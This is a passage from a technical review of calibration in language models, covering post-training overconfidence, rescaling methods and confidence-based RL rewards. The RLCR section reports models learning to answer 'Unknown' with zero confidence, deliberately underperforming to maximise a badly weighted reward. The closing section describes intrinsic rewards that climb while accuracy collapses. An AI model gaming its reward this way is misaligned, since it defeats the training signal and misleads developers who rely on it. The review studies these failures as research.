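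To find out why GRPO hadn't corrected the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses to each question from the starting models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its final decision a probability above 0.99. GRPO reinforces some of the model's own responses, so it had almost none with moderate confidence to reinforce.

A second experiment suggests where the extreme probabilities come from. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that supported the opposite decision. The model's decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new decision was again close to 1. The written reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model reaches the decision token, so the token's probability indicates how clearly the reasoning supports that answer, not how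 likely the answer is to be right.

The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, while the supervised models answered directly, so some of the difference in ECE may come from the response format and not from the training objective. Yaldiz and colleagues also didn't measure answer-level confidence, which could have captured uncertainty that the decision token missed, because the reasoning in separate samples may lead to different answers.

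### Confidence in whole solutions

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, using GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems and measured the probability of the model's solutions and the confidence it stated after solving a problem.

| Measure and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
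| Solution probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both measures as accuracy rose, but both measures became worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. After training, stated confidence ranked them little better than chance. On three code benchmarks, ranking improved instead, as measured by AUROC, so RLVR doesn't always cause this loss.

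Ma and colleagues' main evidence for increased overconfidence is harder to interpret. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They define confidence as the product of all token probabilities, but a 500-token solution would need a typical token probability of 0.9997 to reach 0.88, so the reported values are probably per-token averages or cover only part of the text.

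They also report a *positive calibration error*, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. For solution probability, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this error can never exceed ECE, yet after training it was well above the ECE of 0.248. The figures make sense if the error is averaged over only the outputs in overconfident groups. It could then rise even as total overconfidence fell, because fewer outputs might remain in those groups.

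### Earlier evidence on the stages of post-training

The recent results favour supervised fine-tuning, but log loss doesn't guarantee calibration on tasks unlike the training data. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction fine-tuning significantly damaged calibration, and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. Synthetic training data with little variety did more harm. The instruction-tuned model was trained on its data three times, so it may also have fitted that data too closely, as the image classifiers of 2017 did.

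Other evidence suggests that the preference stage harms calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO. These findings are compatible if both stages can harm calibration, depending on the data and the starting model.

Stated confidence can become better calibrated with reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares a supervised version of Llama 3 8B with one trained further by PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three datasets, each with and without written reasoning. The ECE of stated confidence was lower after PPO in five of the six cases. The largest drop, from 0.437 to 0.257, was on GSM8K with reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Stated confidence remained a weak guide to whether an individual answer was correct, with an AUROC between 0.50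 and 0.68 after PPO.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that post-trained GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities for its answers.

### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 post-trained models. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Across six question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

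Calibration differed between the tests included in the average. Models were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was a hallucination. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where accuracy was high.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed *LifeEval* to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, estimates their age at death, and states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions range from easy (within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80) to very hard (within one year for a young person). US life tables give the true probability that each estimate is close enough, so the researchers could compare it with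 the model's stated probability on every question, without needing a right or wrong outcome.

When the margin increased from one year to 20 years, average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence only partly follows changes in difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

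The ratio of confidence to the true probability is 3.6 at the hardest level and 0.9 at the easiest. Weighting a pooled batch by this confidence would therefore give the hardest questions about four times too much weight relative to the easiest.

The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, although their estimates were only slightly more accurate.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
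|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible estimates would succeed 56.8% of the time, and both groups came close to that limit. The difference in ECE between the groups therefore can't come mainly from accuracy, unlike the fall in ECE after GRPO. The hard-easy effect was also much weaker in the reasoning models. ECE varied widely within each group, from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.063 for Claude Sonnet 4 among the reasoning models, and from 0.085 for GPT-4o to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3 among the chat models.

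The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning or of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in developer, size and age. LifeEval may especially suit reasoning models, since they could work through the survival probabilities before stating a confidence. For the comparisons across tests, the researchers kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form. This left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles, and the excluded puzzles might have given different results. The researchers also excluded 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

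Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. The two measures had similar ECE, though stated confidence was usually lower and often slightly better calibrated. The researchers warn that token probabilities are biased when a model names its answer while reasoning, the problem Yaldiz and colleagues demonstrated by swapping the reasoning.

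None of the 11 models came out in 2026, and the GRPO experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well these results apply to the largest current models. None of the recent public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked covers calibration.

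## Whether miscalibrated confidence can be corrected

Developers can usually correct the average calibration of an overconfident model. A few dozen answers marked right or wrong are often enough, and some methods need no marked answers at all. But training on confidence also depends on how well confidence ranks a model's outputs and on κ, the worst-case ratio between confidence and quality, and both are harder to improve.

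### Rescaling confidence after training

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2017, divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature τ. When there are only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, this divides the log-odds:

log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = log(c / (1 − c)) / τ

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled answers.

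Take the ten outputs in the earlier calibration table. With τ = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. (The best fit to these ten outputs is closer to 1.5, but 2 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
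| Confidence with τ = 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With the outputs in the same three groups, ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. AUROC stays at 0.73, and a developer who keeps the four most confident outputs still gets the same four, three of which are correct. Weighting all ten outputs by corrected confidence gives the correct ones 65% of the weight, slightly less than the 67% from the original scores, because the correction brings the weights closer together.

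*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant, so it can also move all confidences up or down. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the answers by confidence, merges neighboring groups wherever the more confident one is less accurate, and uses each group's accuracy as its corrected confidence. The step function can follow errors of any shape, but it needs enough data to place the steps.

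An increasing correction of a single score can't put a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one, although a staircase can make them tie. (Temperature scaling with more than two options is a partial exception. It keeps the order of the options within a question, but it can reorder questions. With τ = 2, a top answer at 62% falls to 42% if three rivals share the rest equally, while a top answer at 60% falls only to 50% if a single rival has nearly all the rest.)

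The ranking also limits how far κ can fall. In the example with programs of quality 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's original confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 were in the right order, so a suitable curve could map them to the true values and bring κ to 1. In the later version, the worst program had the highest confidence, 0.95. Any order-preserving correction leaves it with at least as much confidence as the best program, whose quality is four times as high. κ therefore can't fall below 4, and it was only 4.2 before the correction.

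### Confidence from the tokens of a solution

The result of rescaling also depends on which score is rescaled. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on three sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP), using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final number.

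Four of the scores were *single-pass*, meaning they reused the token probabilities from the original solution. Each was an arithmetic or geometric mean of these probabilities, taken over the whole solution or only the final answer. The geometric mean is the length-normalised sequence probability, and unlikely tokens lower it more than they lower the arithmetic mean.

The *multi-pass* scores needed further computation. One was P(True). The other used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. The researchers kept the solution fixed, ran the model several times and measured how much its predictions for the answer tokens varied:

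disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Confidence is one minus this disagreement, with a minimum of zero. If half the runs assign "7" a probability of 1 and the other half assign "8" a probability of 1, each run's entropy is zero, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and confidence is 0.31. The table gives the ECE of each score before any correction.

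| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole solution, arithmetic | Whole solution, geometric | Answer only, arithmetic | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
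| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The arithmetic mean over the whole solution had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B's answer-only ECE equals its error rate, which suggests the model assigned almost full confidence to every final number, right or wrong.

Earlier tokens carry some information about errors. For Llama on GSM8K, the running average of token probabilities started at about the same level in right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones. The gap came from many small differences rather than any single token. The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard, which suggests that occasional unlikely tokens are informative too.

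But the low ECE on GSM8K partly reflects a lucky match between the typical token probability and the model's accuracy. Llama's ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K means that its average confidence was between 77% and 88%. On GSMHard its accuracy was 47 points lower, yet an ECE of 0.457 implies an average confidence of about 81%, if the model was overconfident throughout. Average confidence therefore barely changed on the harder questions. In a mixed batch, weighting by confidence would give GSMHard solutions more than twice the weight their accuracy justified, relative to GSM8K solutions. Even on GSM8K, confidence in the worst of the ten bins differed from accuracy by 0.481.

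Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for every model, but the researchers used 100 labelled questions to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset. The rate largely determines the level of confidence. For Llama on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased ECE on those questions from 0.159 to 0.510. Dropout also takes about five runs per solution. For P(True), the researchers tried adding the question about correctness directly to the end of the solution instead of starting a new prompt. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% and matched or improved ECE in 10 of the 15 cases.

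### What the corrections learned, and where they transferred

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling, fitted on labelled answers from the same dataset, both usually reduced ECE sharply. For the answer-only scores, the temperature version of Platt scaling was used. Isotonic regression lowered the answer-only ECE of Llama on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. On GSM8K, the ECE of the four single-pass scores ranged from 0.053 to 0.166 before correction and from 0.054 to 0.056 after it. After correction, ECE could no longer be used to tell which score contained more information.

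A well-calibrated score may contain little information. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of P(True) on GSM8K from 0.315 to 0.016. The fitted slope was only 0.054, so the correction turns a P(True) of 1% into about 55% and one of 99% into about 67%. The model was right 65% of the time. Its corrected confidence varies almost as little as the 60% forecast in the first example, so weighting outputs by it would hardly change the training data. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the fitted slope was negative, so the correction reversed the ranking. The 65% accuracy for the DeepSeek model may be too low, since Ma, Schell and colleagues suspect that their answer checker missed answers in that model's usual format.

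Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. Llama needed fewer on GSMHard than on the easier datasets, because a random sample of hard questions contains more confident mistakes. At Llama's accuracy, 50 answers include about 9 mistakes on GSM8K and about 32 on GSMHard. The researchers suggest including more wrong answers in the calibration set. That could make better use of a small number of labels, but the developer would have to account for the changed error rate when fitting the correction.

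The corrections transferred unevenly. The next table shows the change in answer-only ECE when the researchers fitted a correction in one setting and applied it unchanged in another. Negative numbers are improvements. Llama is Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen is Qwen3-4B.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
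| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

A correction fitted on easy questions helps on hard ones but is too weak, while one fitted on hard questions can make a model underconfident on easy ones. The best correction also differs between models. On GSM8K, the best temperature was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama, and using Qwen's temperature on Llama raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. The new ECE equals Llama's accuracy, so the correction must have pushed nearly all its confidences to about zero.

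Some of the improvements need the same scrutiny. Qwen's GSMHard temperature is even higher, at 4.48, and applying it to Llama lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.304. But Llama answers only 35% of those questions correctly, so near-zero confidence would give a similar ECE. The lower ECE probably reflects a shift from severe overconfidence to severe underconfidence.

A developer who fits a correction once, on one kind of question, can't assume it will still hold a few training rounds later, because the model's proposals change as it trains and prompts vary in difficulty.

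### Errors that cancel in the average

Even a correction fitted to the right mixture of questions can miss errors in opposite directions. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) defines a *miscalibration field* as the difference between the true chance of success and the model's confidence on each input. A reliability diagram averages this field over all inputs with the same confidence, so overconfidence in one region can cancel underconfidence in another.

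One test used 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. The log-odds implied by the model's confidence were too high by 1 in one cluster, correct in another and too low by 1 in the third. At a confidence of 70%, the true success rates are 46%, 70% and 86%. If the clusters are equally common, these average 67.5%, so the overall calibration looks good. But the ratio of confidence to success rate is 1.52 in the overconfident cluster and 0.81 in the underconfident one, which gives a κ of about 1.9. No correction based on confidence alone can reduce κ, because all three clusters have the same confidence.

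Their method looks for such regions without knowing the clusters in advance. It trains a small network to place inputs on a map, then estimates the error at each point by averaging (outcome − confidence) over nearby inputs. The training rewards maps on which these local averages are far from zero, because mixing overconfident and underconfident inputs would pull the averages toward zero. A penalty for neighbourhoods with too few points stops the network from isolating every example and fitting noise. On the three clusters, the estimated errors had a 0.95 correlation with the true ones.

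Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks. Hidden regions were common, but some models were miscalibrated in much the same way everywhere. Where the regions differed strongly, local correction reduced errors that isotonic regression and temperature scaling had left.

Local correction can therefore lower κ between different kinds of question, but it helps little when training compares several answers to one question. In an overconfident region, the method multiplies every confidence by the same factor. If the map depends only on the question, the confidences of all answers to that question shrink by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. In an underconfident region, the method moves every confidence the same fraction of the way to 100%, which makes the weights more equal. Because the method needs many examples in each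 neighbourhood, it also averages a very rare kind of error with its neighbours, and a rare error can determine κ.

### Using the base model instead of labels

Labels are expensive when only an expert can provide them. Since base models are often well calibrated, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a base model's probabilities to choose the temperature for its post-trained version. Their method is called DACA, for disagreement-aware confidence alignment. For multiple-choice questions it picks the τ that minimises the average of

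Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i(τ))

where p_i is the base model's probability for option i and q_i(τ) is the post-trained model's probability after scaling. The average covers only the questions on which both models choose the same option.

Including questions on which the two models disagree would distort the temperature. Suppose the base model gives B 60% and C 20%, while the post-trained model picks C with 95%. The 20% is the base model's estimate for C, but the post-trained model is usually more accurate and may well be right. Luo and colleagues prove that when the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability (25% with four options), the best temperature for that question is infinite. Fitting the temperature on many such questions makes the post-trained model underconfident.

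DACA was tested on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each. The table shows ECE and maximum calibration error (the gap in the worst bin), both averaged over subjects.

| Model | ECE: original | DACA | Labelled temperature | Worst bin: original | DACA | Labelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.382 | 0.237 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.485 | 0.270 | 0.298 |
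| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.338 | 0.199 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.369 | 0.243 | 0.274 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, partly because temperature scaling had few labels for each subject. DACA reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy by 34% to 44%, but the gap was still at least 20 points. These gaps are differences, so they don't determine κ, which depends on the ratio of confidence to accuracy. If confidence in a bin is 24 points too high, that ratio is 1.3 when 70% of the answers are right and 3.4 when only 10% are.

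The base model doesn't have to belong to the same family as the model being calibrated. DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070 using Gemma 3 12B's base model. It also reduced Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE on open-ended TruthfulQA answers from 0.310 to 0.052, with P(True) as the confidence score.

DACA doesn't account for the fact that agreement between the models is evidence that an answer is right. If a calibrated base model is right on 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence, it is probably right more often on the ones that a stronger model also chooses. The stronger model is likely to be less accurate where the two disagree, yet DACA applies the same temperature there. The stronger model's confidence may therefore end up too low on agreed answers and too high on disputed ones, with the two errors partly cancelling in the average.

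### A guarantee without ground truth

DACA isn't guaranteed to improve a particular model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee, assuming that a weaker *reference* model is calibrated. In the paper's introductory example, a strong model estimates the probability that an investment will double in value. It gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the rest, an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, 50% of the investments must double, so the strong model's forecasts can't all be right.

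The method finds the nearest set of forecasts that is compatible with the reference. With squared error as the distance, it raises the 10% forecast to 20% and the 70% forecast to 80%. This lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%. In general, Kong and colleagues prove that such an improvement is possible if and only if the two models' forecasts can't both be calibrated. In the worst case, the improvement equals the distance the forecasts have to move.

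The guarantee covers only the average loss, so the correction can still raise κ. Suppose the true rates for two groups are 10% and 90%, and the original forecasts are 10% and 70%. The ratios of forecast to true rate are 1 and 0.78, so κ is 1.29. If the correction changes the forecasts to 20% and 80%, the ratios become 2 and 0.89, and κ rises to 2.25 even though the Brier score improves.

For language models, the researchers used the base model as the reference for its post-trained version. They rounded both models' confidences to the nearest percentage point and learned a table that converts each answer and confidence from the post-trained model into a corrected confidence. After that, they no longer needed the base model. The results below are ECE on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU.

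| Model and test | Original | Labelled temperature | DACA | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
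| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

The correction can change answers as well as confidences, but accuracy never fell in these six cases and rose by at most 0.2 points. It helped Llama less than the alternatives did. The researchers attribute this to the Llama base model, which had low confidence in unusually many answers and so provided less information. A well-calibrated reference isn't necessarily useful. ECE fell much less when the researchers used an artificial reference that gave every option the same probability, with the options in random order.

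No real reference is perfectly calibrated. The researchers prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect references. The promised improvement shrinks by an amount proportional to the square root of the reference's calibration error, and it can disappear. Checking the reference takes at least a few labels. The method also requires a small number of possible reports, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended writing.

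### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Instead of correcting confidence afterwards, a developer can make it part of the training reward. In RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model states a confidence c after its answer and receives

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also gains by answering as well as it can.

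The balance between the two terms affects whether the model has a reason to try to answer correctly. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), and a model can get the maximum of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 0.5, so on hard questions a wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than a real attempt.

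Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models can learn these strategies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. One of the training datasets was a version of HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, from which they had removed some of the source texts. The table shows accuracy.

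| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some models were answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the term did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, so a bad incentive doesn't always take effect. On every dataset, RLCR's accuracy stayed within about two points of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone. On BigMath, RLCR's stated confidence was well calibrated, while training on correctness alone left the model overconfident.

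Another way to protect accuracy is to train reasoning and stated confidence towards different targets, as Ma, Wen and colleagues do with DCPO, the method they propose in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. If the target were a single outcome and the model had a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty for stating confidence c would be 0.6 − 0.2c, which the model would minimise by stating 100% confidence. Smoothing reduces this problem, since the penalty is smallest at 60% confidence if the target is a success rate of 60%.

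### Why stated confidence stays on a few high values

Even a sound reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). All three mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

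Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model moved probability between a few common confidence values until the average was about right, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard test, than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR reduced the average error but left much of the variation in error between easy and hard questions, and κ would count that variation in full.

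The cause is how reinforcement learning updates the model. It pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to the probability the model already gives that value, multiplied by the difference between the value's expected reward and the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

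Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the targets still average 0.6. Because the model solves many questions either every time or never, 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the method draws the same number of examples for each target value. It trains confidence on all responses but reasoning only on correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate bad solutions.

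The researchers tested this with five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, on 16 benchmarks. They report lower calibration error, better discrimination and comparable accuracy. Unlike rescaling, this training can improve the ranking of answers to the same question, because its targets for right and wrong answers are half a point apart. It is therefore more relevant to selecting proposals, but to meet those targets on new questions, the model must still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

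Fine-tuning can also follow reinforcement learning, and in an experiment by Xie and colleagues it sharply lowered ECE and raised accuracy. Their TriviaQA results suggest that it reduced more than the average error. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio of confidence to accuracy varied by a factor of about 1.4 across the four middle confidence groups. For the copy trained with GRPO, it varied by a factor of roughly 60 between the fifth and sixth groups alone. However, each group contains a tenth of the answers, so errors on rare kinds of question could still be much larger than the factor of 1.4 suggests.

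## What happened when models were trained on their own confidence

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning without an answer key. They use an *intrinsic reward*, computed only from the model's own probabilities or from the agreement among its samples. This is the most direct test of whether confidence can replace quality in training. In most of these experiments, accuracy rises at first, sometimes as fast as it does when the reward comes from known answers. Then it falls while the intrinsic reward keeps rising.

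### Rewards computed from the model itself

The table lists the main intrinsic rewards for an output of T tokens. Here p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, y_t is the token sampled from it, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Intuitor |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | RENT, EM-RL |
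| Average log probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | RLSC |
| Majority vote | 1 if the output's final answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 | TTRL |

Self-certainty and negative entropy both give a higher reward when one token dominates the distribution. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, changing the probabilities from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 raises self-certainty from 0.43 to 2.08 and lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.17. Under either score, the reward at that step is the same whether the model then draws the likely token or an unlikely one.

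The 2025 papers on Intuitor, RENT and TTRL reported better reasoning, mainly in mathematics. RENT and TTRL focused on *test-time training*, in which the model practises on the test problems without seeing the answers. This is a narrower achievement than general improvement from a large training set. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared the five rewards under similar conditions and trained models with each one long enough to see what happened after the early gains.

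### How majority voting changes the odds

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that give the most common answer to a question. In each round, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it stood at the start of that round. The optimum multiplies the probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Outputs with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their factor is e^(1/β), while every other output has a factor of 1. The odds of the majority answer therefore become

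p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and appears in 40% of the samples, while the right answer appears in 35%.

| Answer | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (wrong) | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if the 40% answer had been right, accuracy would have climbed to 93% by the same steps. The size of the lead doesn't matter either, because a vote won by one sample gives the same reward as a unanimous one. The share keeps growing because each round starts from the latest model, which is the same compounding that produced κ^t earlier. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the share would stop at 64%.

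He et al. prove that p approaches 100% under two assumptions, one of which is that the majority answer never changes. That assumption is safe only when the vote is large. If 55% of outputs give one answer and 45% give another, a majority vote over eight outputs picks the less common answer 26% of the time and ties another 26%. Luck in the first rounds could then decide which answer comes to dominate.

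The other assumption, as the main text states it, is that p rises in every round. This isn't enough, because a share that went from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, with each gain half the last, would never pass 60%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, in which every round covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Once p is close to 1, the remaining share is multiplied by a nearly constant factor each round. For β = 1, this factor is 0.37 if every round reaches its optimum, but 0.94 if each covers only a tenth of the distance.

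The main experiments used small gradient steps and no KL penalty, so the theorem predicts the direction of their training but not its speed. The paper only sketches a proof for the other rewards and states that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Its broader claim, that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution as in the earlier sharpening theory, therefore rests mostly on experiments.

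One experiment checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, with a separate training run for each and 1,024 samples per vote. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem made up 7% to 15% of the samples. That answer stayed the most common throughout, and after 50 steps it made up 98.5% to 99.8%.

### The rise and fall

For their central comparison, He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO to match the majority answer among its own eight samples, and the other to match the known answers. They tested both on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

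Early in training, the majority-vote copy did as well as the copy trained with known answers, and sometimes better. Its intrinsic reward then kept rising while its test accuracy fell, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the decline. The reward also agreed less and less often with the reward that the known answers would have given.

The researchers varied four training settings for each of the five rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With majority voting, runs that used more samples per vote collapsed sooner. Those with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most frequent answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently. When the researchers split each batch into single-example updates, training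 collapsed within 20 steps because the model was learning from rewards computed for an earlier version.

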